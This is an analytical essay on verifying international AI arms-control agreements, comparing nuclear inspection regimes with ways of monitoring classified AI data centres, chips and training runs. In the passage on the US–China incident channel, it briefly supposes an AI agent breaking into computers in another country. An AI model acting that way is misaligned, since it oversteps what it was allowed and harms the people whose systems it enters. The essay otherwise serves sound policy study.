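Russian officials have lost the same access to American missiles, though the United States publishes more about its forces. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, of which roughly 1,770 are deployed. Each of its 400 land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three. Both sides could rearm bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarines would take months, and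 adding them to land-based missiles would probably take years. Satellites and other intelligence might detect parts of such a build-up, but inspectors could have counted the warheads.

### Did inspection fail, or did relations?

New START's inspections ended for political reasons. Before the pandemic, both sides used nearly their full quotas, and in the years when inspections took place, the United States never found that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. The Russian Foreign Ministry had complaints, but according to BusinessDay, it thought the treaty had largely achieved its aims and made the two forces more transparent and predictable. In 2023 Putin objected to letting Americans in during a war, but he did not claim that their inspections had stopped working.

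The INF case is different because inspections had ended in 2001, before the violation. Even if they had continued, inspectors would have been checking that old missiles had not returned to listed sites. They might have seen a 9M729, but they could not have learned its range from the outside. Remote sensors and other intelligence revealed the violation, and the two governments then had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

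Critics on the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that Russia's conduct showed that agreements nobody can enforce do nothing for American security. New START had no penalty for refusing inspectors beyond the other side's right to stop cooperating as well. But its limits were still useful after the inspections stopped. As far as American intelligence could tell, Russia stayed at or very near the limit of 1,550 warheads through 2024, although it had the missiles to go well beyond that.

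The difficulty seems to have extended beyond these two treaties. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. They conclude that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The drop after the 1990s is consistent with this, but a count of treaties can't distinguish a loss of trust from a loss of interest in new treaties.

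The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the United States, Russia or China will allow inspectors from one another's countries in the near future. One of its analysts has co-written a proposal for states to make their forces easier to monitor by satellite instead. Satellites could verify the number of missile launchers and track bombers. That would restore roughly what could be counted under the SALT agreements in the 1970s, but not the warhead checks that inspectors later carried out.

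## What outsiders could see of a classified AI project, and what only inspectors could check

Satellite images show about as much of a large AI data centre as they do of a missile silo. They show the data centre's cooling plant and power lines, but not the computation inside its chips. How much this limit matters depends on what a government is keeping secret.

### Secret use and secret development

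A government can use commercial AI models for secret work or develop models in secret. Most public evidence concerns secret use. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their systems on its classified networks. Oracle soon became the eighth, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

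The models in these deals are commercial products, or versions of them, and the Pentagon can swap one for another. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other companies' models by September, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The main secrets are the data officers give the models and how they use the answers.

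A Pentagon plan would come closer to secret development. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies would use specially approved data centres to train copies of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until now the models could process such material but not be trained on it. The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified data first.

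The United States also classifies some of its tests of commercial models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would run classified tests. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

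Even the rules for the review are secret. In August the White House said they were finished but would not disclose their contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they did, a company might be unable to let foreign inspectors test even a model it sells to the public.

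These examples are all American and show nothing about what China or other states classify. None shows a government secretly training a leading model from scratch, but such a project would leave little public trace if the secret were well kept.

### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, finds them using news reports, permits and satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Once the analysts knew what one Amazon site looked like, they could recognise another in Mississippi knowing only its county.

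Analysts can also estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the pumping rate of the cooling water, which implied almost exactly the same figure.

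Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the size of the building, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

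In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 78%. Most of the missing sites are probably not hidden. Some are too small to attract attention, and Epoch AI has concentrated on the United States. A government running a classified project could also withhold the permits and company statements that make the photographs easier to interpret.

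*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before outsiders can no longer find it. It cites a program that searched satellite images for data centres and, in its sample, found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Cooling probably explains the cut-off. A 10-megawatt site, which holds roughly 10,000 advanced chips, needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

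The 10-megawatt limit comes from this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The result also doesn't include how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it searched 50,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 500 false alarms, and might need inspectors or informants to do it.

These figures are for sites that nobody tried to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied an extreme case in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They found that a hidden site is easiest to detect during construction, and that a site technicians can't easily enter is bad for training. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384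 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days.

### Following power, chips and people

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and a foreign government would normally need the host country's cooperation to see the records.

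Chip purchases are harder to hide. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million chips would still be ten times as many as a large training site needs, and knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are.

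Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. This should work best for new chips, since inspectors could record each one before it could go missing. For chips already sold, they would have to start with what the owners declared.

Intercepted messages and informants can reveal what a site is for as well as where it is. Vladimir Pasechnik could explain the purpose of a Soviet laboratory because he had run one, and an engineer on a secret AI project could do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists intelligence work, protected whistleblowing and staff interviews among the methods that need little new technology. It adds that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people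 take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government may also be unable to publish such evidence without exposing its source, as in the 9M729 dispute.

### How much computing 150 megawatts allows

Suppose satellites find a site whose computers can draw 150 megawatts, not counting the power for cooling. Teague and colleagues estimate that this would run about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips average 40% of that speed, then in 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

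100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and two of the four would forbid a run of 10²⁶.

The calculation needs updating for current practice. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Newer chips also do more work per megawatt, though not all countries have the same ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts for its computers. For the Nebraska site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 and 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 and 395 megawatts in 2028. Scaling each of these to 150 megawatts, with 8-bit numbers and the same 40%, gives:

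| Chips at a 150-megawatt site | Equivalent number of H100s | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei's mix at Horinger, 2026 | 71,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Google's mix at Omaha, 2026 | 126,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Google's projected mix at Omaha, 2028 | 343,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

If an analyst did not know whether a site had Huawei's mix of chips or Google's, and their power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, they would put the site's monthly capacity between about 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. They could tell that the site was able to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but not whether it had done so.

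A data centre's cooling towers would look much the same whether it had spent the month training one model, answering questions for millions of users or simulating weapons. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site, even when the owner has announced the site publicly. This resembles the problem of 1972, when satellites could count silos but not warheads. A treaty could borrow SALT II's counting rule and treat every large site as if it only trained models. That would be easy to check, but a country with many ordinary chatbot users would use up its allowance without training anything. Data centres are also harder to judge than silos because their operators can switch them from a permitted task to a forbidden one by changing the software.

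### Counting chips and tracing cables

Inspectors could start by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the count with the host's declaration, then installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. Counting every chip would be slow, but a sample might be enough. Some current systems hold 72 chips in a rack, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 racks. If the host had secretly removed the chips from 5% of the racks, inspectors who opened 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one empty one.

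Counting the chips would show a rival how much computing power the host had and how modern its chips were. Walking through the building could also reveal how it is guarded and which power or cooling equipment a saboteur should attack. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could begin immediately because the visits need no new technology, but they are judging feasibility rather than reporting a trial between rival states.

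The cables are useful evidence because the many chips training one large model have to share corrections to the model, called gradients, after each step. Chips that are only answering users' questions can work in small separate groups. Inspectors could therefore trace the cables and switches to see whether the groups of chips can exchange data fast enough to train one model together.

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting these connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site. To see why this might work, suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, so a full set of corrections is two terabytes. A link that carries one megabyte a second is ample for text, but would need 23 days to send the set once. Even if engineers compressed the corrections a hundredfold, sending one set would take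 more than five hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

This method exposes the design of the network but none of the code, data or models, so it protects secrets much as the covers over warheads did under START I. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though they don't report a test against a state trying to get around it. It would suit a site where a government says it only uses commercial models for secret work, but would be no help where the government is allowed to train models, since training needs the fast connections.

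### Checking the records and repeating the work

At a site with fast connections, inspectors would need some account of what the chips had been doing. The host could log every job, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden training run. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. On the original assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million of them, so the host would have to account for at least 90% of the time to rule one out. With a limit of 10²⁴, it would have to account for 99%.

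The log could be false, so the inspectors would need independent measurements. Baker and colleagues discuss power meters, and devices that intercept data on the cables between chips. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a task when a state is trying to disguise it. The interception devices would capture much more, so the host would want to be sure that they weren't sending its data abroad.

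Even an accurate log with the names of the jobs removed could give away military secrets. A sudden rise in the use of a model that analyses targets, for instance, might warn an enemy of an attack. The host could delay releasing the log, but the inspectors would then learn of any violation later.

The most direct way to check a log is to repeat some of the work. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could choose two consecutive copies, take the data and code that the host says it used between them, and rerun that part of the training. If the result matches the second copy, the host probably did the work it declared. Repeating 1% of a month's work on 100,000 chips would take 1,000 similar chips a month.

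Repeating a model's training exposes the most valuable secrets. An inspector who learned how a missile was built still had to build one, whereas someone who copies a finished model can use it at once. If the Pentagon trains models on surveillance reports, repeating the training faithfully would require those reports too. The work would therefore have to happen in a computing centre that both governments trusted to prevent leaks, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

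The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved how to detect data and code that a host has designed to fool inspectors who repeat only part of a computation. In mid-2025 they wrote that many of the technologies they discuss had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that states could probably get around the ones that monitor chips until research had advanced a good deal.

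### Why compute is an imperfect measure

All these checks assume that a dangerous model needs a great deal of computing. That becomes less true as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability halve every year. After four years, work that once took 150 megawatts would take

150 / 2⁴ ≈ 9.4 megawatts,

even with the same chips. That is just below the size at which the satellite search program stopped finding sites. A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep up, but it would then apply to many more buildings, including universities and ordinary companies.

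A state could also spread the training over several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Twenty of them would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip site, and each would draw about 7.5 megawatts. They would work less efficiently because data moves more slowly between cities than between racks, though researchers are reducing that disadvantage. Inspectors would have to visit more and smaller sites, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory makes a host more likely to refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the necessary computing shrinks. Tracking chips from the factory should be less affected, because inspectors can record each chip however few others it is used with.

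Compute is an even weaker guide when a secret project starts with a finished model. The Pentagon's plan starts with copies of commercial models, so the companies will already have done the most expensive training in their own data centres. One of the four proposed agreements sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. On the original assumptions, the 150-megawatt site could reach that limit in about 42 minutes, so its records would have to account for almost the whole month.

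## Would a state admit inspectors to a classified AI project? The arguments

Inspectors would probably need a secret data centre's records, or copies of its work, to rule out forbidden training there. No treaty has yet required a government to provide either, so predictions about whether a government would agree are based on comparisons with older weapons and on what leaders say.

### The argument that AI would be no harder than nuclear weapons

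Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early case for optimism. He considered only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, and assumed that the chips would help with verification, for example by keeping a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces. He asked whether each objection that states had raised to nuclear inspections would be a bigger problem for AI. He called a difficulty manageable if states had adopted a nuclear agreement despite a difficulty at least as great, and the agreement had worked.

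Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Nearly all states have also declared their civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects them. Some have let its inspectors and cameras near the centrifuges that enrich uranium, even though the design of these machines is a valuable secret. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, nobody has ever substantiated a leak of the agency's confidential information, though the agency was judging itself. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, provided that developers could not get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips.

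He also points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then all the plants a state declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, using buildings next to plants that inspectors were visiting. Dozens of states then accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into many other places at 24 hours' notice. Washington and Moscow also inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

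Baker's optimism depends on two preparations, which he calls "tall orders". Engineers must find secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are being used for. Governments must set up a limited inspection system that they can extend quickly once they want to.

His comparison works better for a commercial data centre than for a classified project. Inspectors under the INF Treaty and START I went to missile bases and factory gates, not to the laboratories that designed warheads. He also bases his point about growth only on systems that grew. The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspectors in 1972 and still has none, and the 2002 treaty that followed START I had no verification system of its own. A weak system may lead to a strong one, or it may be all that states ever accept.

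Baker expected states to put up with less trouble over AI than over nuclear weapons, because AI ranked lower among their security worries. That obstacle has shrunk since 2023, now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI in person.

### What later proposals added

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a whole treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. On the assumptions used earlier for a 150-megawatt site, 16 chips would reach the monitored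 level in

10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days,

but would need about five years to reach the banned level.

Scher and colleagues, like Baker, would build the system up in stages. But they doubt that the chips' own reports can be trusted yet, so inspectors would start with continuing physical access to the chips. Governments would therefore have to accept the most intrusive checks at the beginning, when they trusted each other least.

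The draft also restricts research that could advance AI without larger training runs. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, who in a classified project know the secrets the host wants to protect. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, are more doubtful about the nuclear comparison. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. No such measurement shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a good objection to a treaty requiring safe behaviour, but a weaker one to a limit on computing, since inspectors can count chips and trace cables.

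Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control "may not be now". They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by sharing information rather than by limiting weapons. One such agreement, the Stockholm Document of 1986, came a year before the INF Treaty.

### How checking can feed the fear of spying

Daley examines a more modest bargain. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let a joint technical body monitor it, but neither would have to stop developing AI. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records. The body would compare these records with chip counts and ask for access if the two did not match.

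He argues that even this bargain could undermine itself. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the first government's fear of spying.

AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis gets more out of the same records. If a figure as simple as weekly chip use falls sharply after three months near the maximum, a rival might guess that a training run has just ended, and could test the guess against satellite images, job advertisements and published research. The host also has to worry about what its rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyse the figures it has stored. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

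The test ban talks of 1963 fit this pattern, but the INF Treaty fits it less well. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect suspect sites anywhere and accepted the remaining doubt. A government can stop the cycle by lowering its standard for verification if it thinks a small violation would matter little. That may be harder with AI, since one hidden training run could matter more than a few hidden SS-20 missiles.

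Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability: the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore everything else. The covers over warheads under START I served a similar purpose. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says this doesn't show that the method would work against a hostile state.

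Daley also thinks experts whom both sides trust should test possible ways of cheating, under conditions agreed beforehand. Opponents would then find it harder to produce a new technical objection each time agreement came close. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system, though Daley thinks AI can't wait that long. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

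### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an AI agreement and break it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute, they argue that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and what they see as a very poor Soviet and Russian record of compliance. They think Washington should instead deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

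Dodge and Hochberg may well be right that a treaty would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. But that is a reason to want inspectors in China, if they could detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg say inspectors could not, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. This is true of using a model but much less true of training one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

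Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time cannot be inspected, yet their policy requires the United States to track chips closely enough to keep them out of China. They admit that some chips get past the present controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips would also be missing from a treaty's inventory, so this evidence counts against both a treaty and the policy they favor. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper that makes these claims, and that they edited it.

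The Soviet and Russian compliance record is more mixed than they suggest. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the biological weapons programme and the 9M729 missile all broke agreements that gave inspectors no access at the time. Under START I, which did, Washington found that Russia had stayed within the central limits. Perhaps inspection deterred cheating, or perhaps Moscow accepted inspectors only for limits it meant to keep. In either case, Washington would learn something about China's intentions from its willingness to accept inspectors.

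China could also refuse inspectors if it is behind. Khrushchev wrote that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness, and China may have a similar worry about its chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Inspectors who counted Chinese chips would find out whether he was right.

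Dodge and Hochberg treat chip controls as the alternative to an agreement, while Chinese commentators tend to describe them as an obstacle to one. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). His comment was about relations in general and new American limits on remote access to chips, not about inspectors.

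### A lead that might last

Daley says his bargain would fail if a large enough lead in AI gave one country a lasting monopoly, because that country would gain from surprise and have no reason to warn its rival.

Some American officials talk as if the AI race could have a final winner. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, short for "super intelligence," is his administration's term for AI. Bessent had said in June that a Chinese lead was the country's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

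A simple calculation shows how such beliefs affect a decision. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a monitored agreement at 60. It will refuse the agreement if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. Now suppose it also believes there is a 20% chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Racing is then worth 80 times its chance of winning when there is no disaster, so that chance must exceed

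60 / 80 = 75%

before it refuses. Fear of a shared disaster makes agreement easier, and confidence in victory makes it harder. The two governments can't both have a 75% chance of winning, but both may think they do.

The best reply is that a lead may not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American government's broadcaster, VOA. The narrow gap makes an American monopoly less likely, but it also gives China a reason to keep racing, as the Soviet Union did when the United States was ahead in MIRVs.

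A government might also fear that inspections would help a rival sabotage its data centres. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Baker's comparison with nuclear bases is weaker here, because attacking a missile base risks nuclear war, while a state might hope to damage a data centre without starting one.

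### Copied models and outdated rules

Inspectors who watched Soviet crews cut up a missile knew it was gone, but inspectors could not be sure an AI model was gone, because its owner might have kept a copy. Daley points out that if a monitor discovers a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning.

Timing therefore matters. A site with 100,000 H100s can carry out 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A quarterly report of chip use from the host might arrive two months after the model was finished, while a weekly report would leave about three weeks to respond before training ended. Daley wants checks during training, quick access to suspect sites, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or lost access to markets. A stolen or hidden copy would still need chips to run, so inspectors could limit how widely a state used it.

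Negotiators may also be too slow for the technology. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons, whereas AI changes every six to 24 months. At Votkinsk, the two governments took a year and a half to agree on detailed procedures for one X-ray machine. A limit on training also would not cover some improvements. Daley gives the example of models that gain new abilities when they use more computing to reason about each answer.

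Baker proposes giving inspectors flexible powers from the start. He says the IAEA's system was slow to repair partly because each state had to ratify its own Additional Protocol. Scher and colleagues would let a small council, initially just the United States and China, change the limits. That would be faster than renegotiating a treaty, but a government with a classified project might not want rules that could later require more access. A veto over changes would let it protect its secrets, but the rules might then fall behind again.

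### What a database of past treaties can predict

Some researchers have used data on many agreements instead of relying on a few famous cases. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements, and about 60 people spent two days working with it in April 2026. Two of the resulting analyses deal with inspection.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Such bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

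For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors to investigate anything unusual. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. The new agency might struggle to hire staff, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether Washington and Beijing would agree to this.

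Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. They used six variables:

- the number of ways of checking compliance
- how deep inspectors' access went
- whether inspections happened automatically or the host could delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks covered
- whether inspectors were independent of the parties
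- what the agreement said about national technical means

They gave the first two a weight of 2, the next two 1.5, and the others less. Users of their online tool can change the weights.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
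| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 |

On average, agreements about high-risk weapons scored only 14 points higher than those about low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the highest scores better than danger does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand thorough checks from each other. They expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access to systems or training data.

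The scores are based on the treaties' written terms, not on how well inspections worked, and they depend on the chosen weights. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets observers visit any station at any time, yet the treaty scores 17.35. The five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty is therefore too small to mean much.

The database is an even weaker guide to whether states would agree to inspections. It includes only agreements that governments reached, not failures such as the MIRV ban of 1970, so it gives no estimate of how often governments refuse. The three highest scores also come from the same two countries within 23 years, which makes them closer to one case than three. They support the modest claim that rivals have accepted intrusive checks when both wanted them.

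### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except that Beijing calls the technology AI and Washington calls it super intelligence. Both descriptions say the governments would exchange views on its "risks and benefits", and neither mentions verification.

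An incident channel needs no inspectors because each government decides what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One incident likely to trigger a report was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. Accidents in classified projects would be especially awkward to report, since doing so could reveal that the project existed. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow.

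Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange comes closest to verification, because inspectors would need tests that both sides accepted. But sharing a method does not give either side access to the other's models, and some of the American government's tests are classified.

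Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

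No written statement released after the talks included the US and Chinese leaders' agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Inspectors would find compliance very hard to check, because an officer can approve a machine's recommendation in a second and a programmer can remove the need for approval after the inspectors have left, and counting chips would not reveal either.

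Trump's remarks are mixed. Frudd quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In these statements, neither government offered to let the other's inspectors into an AI site. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
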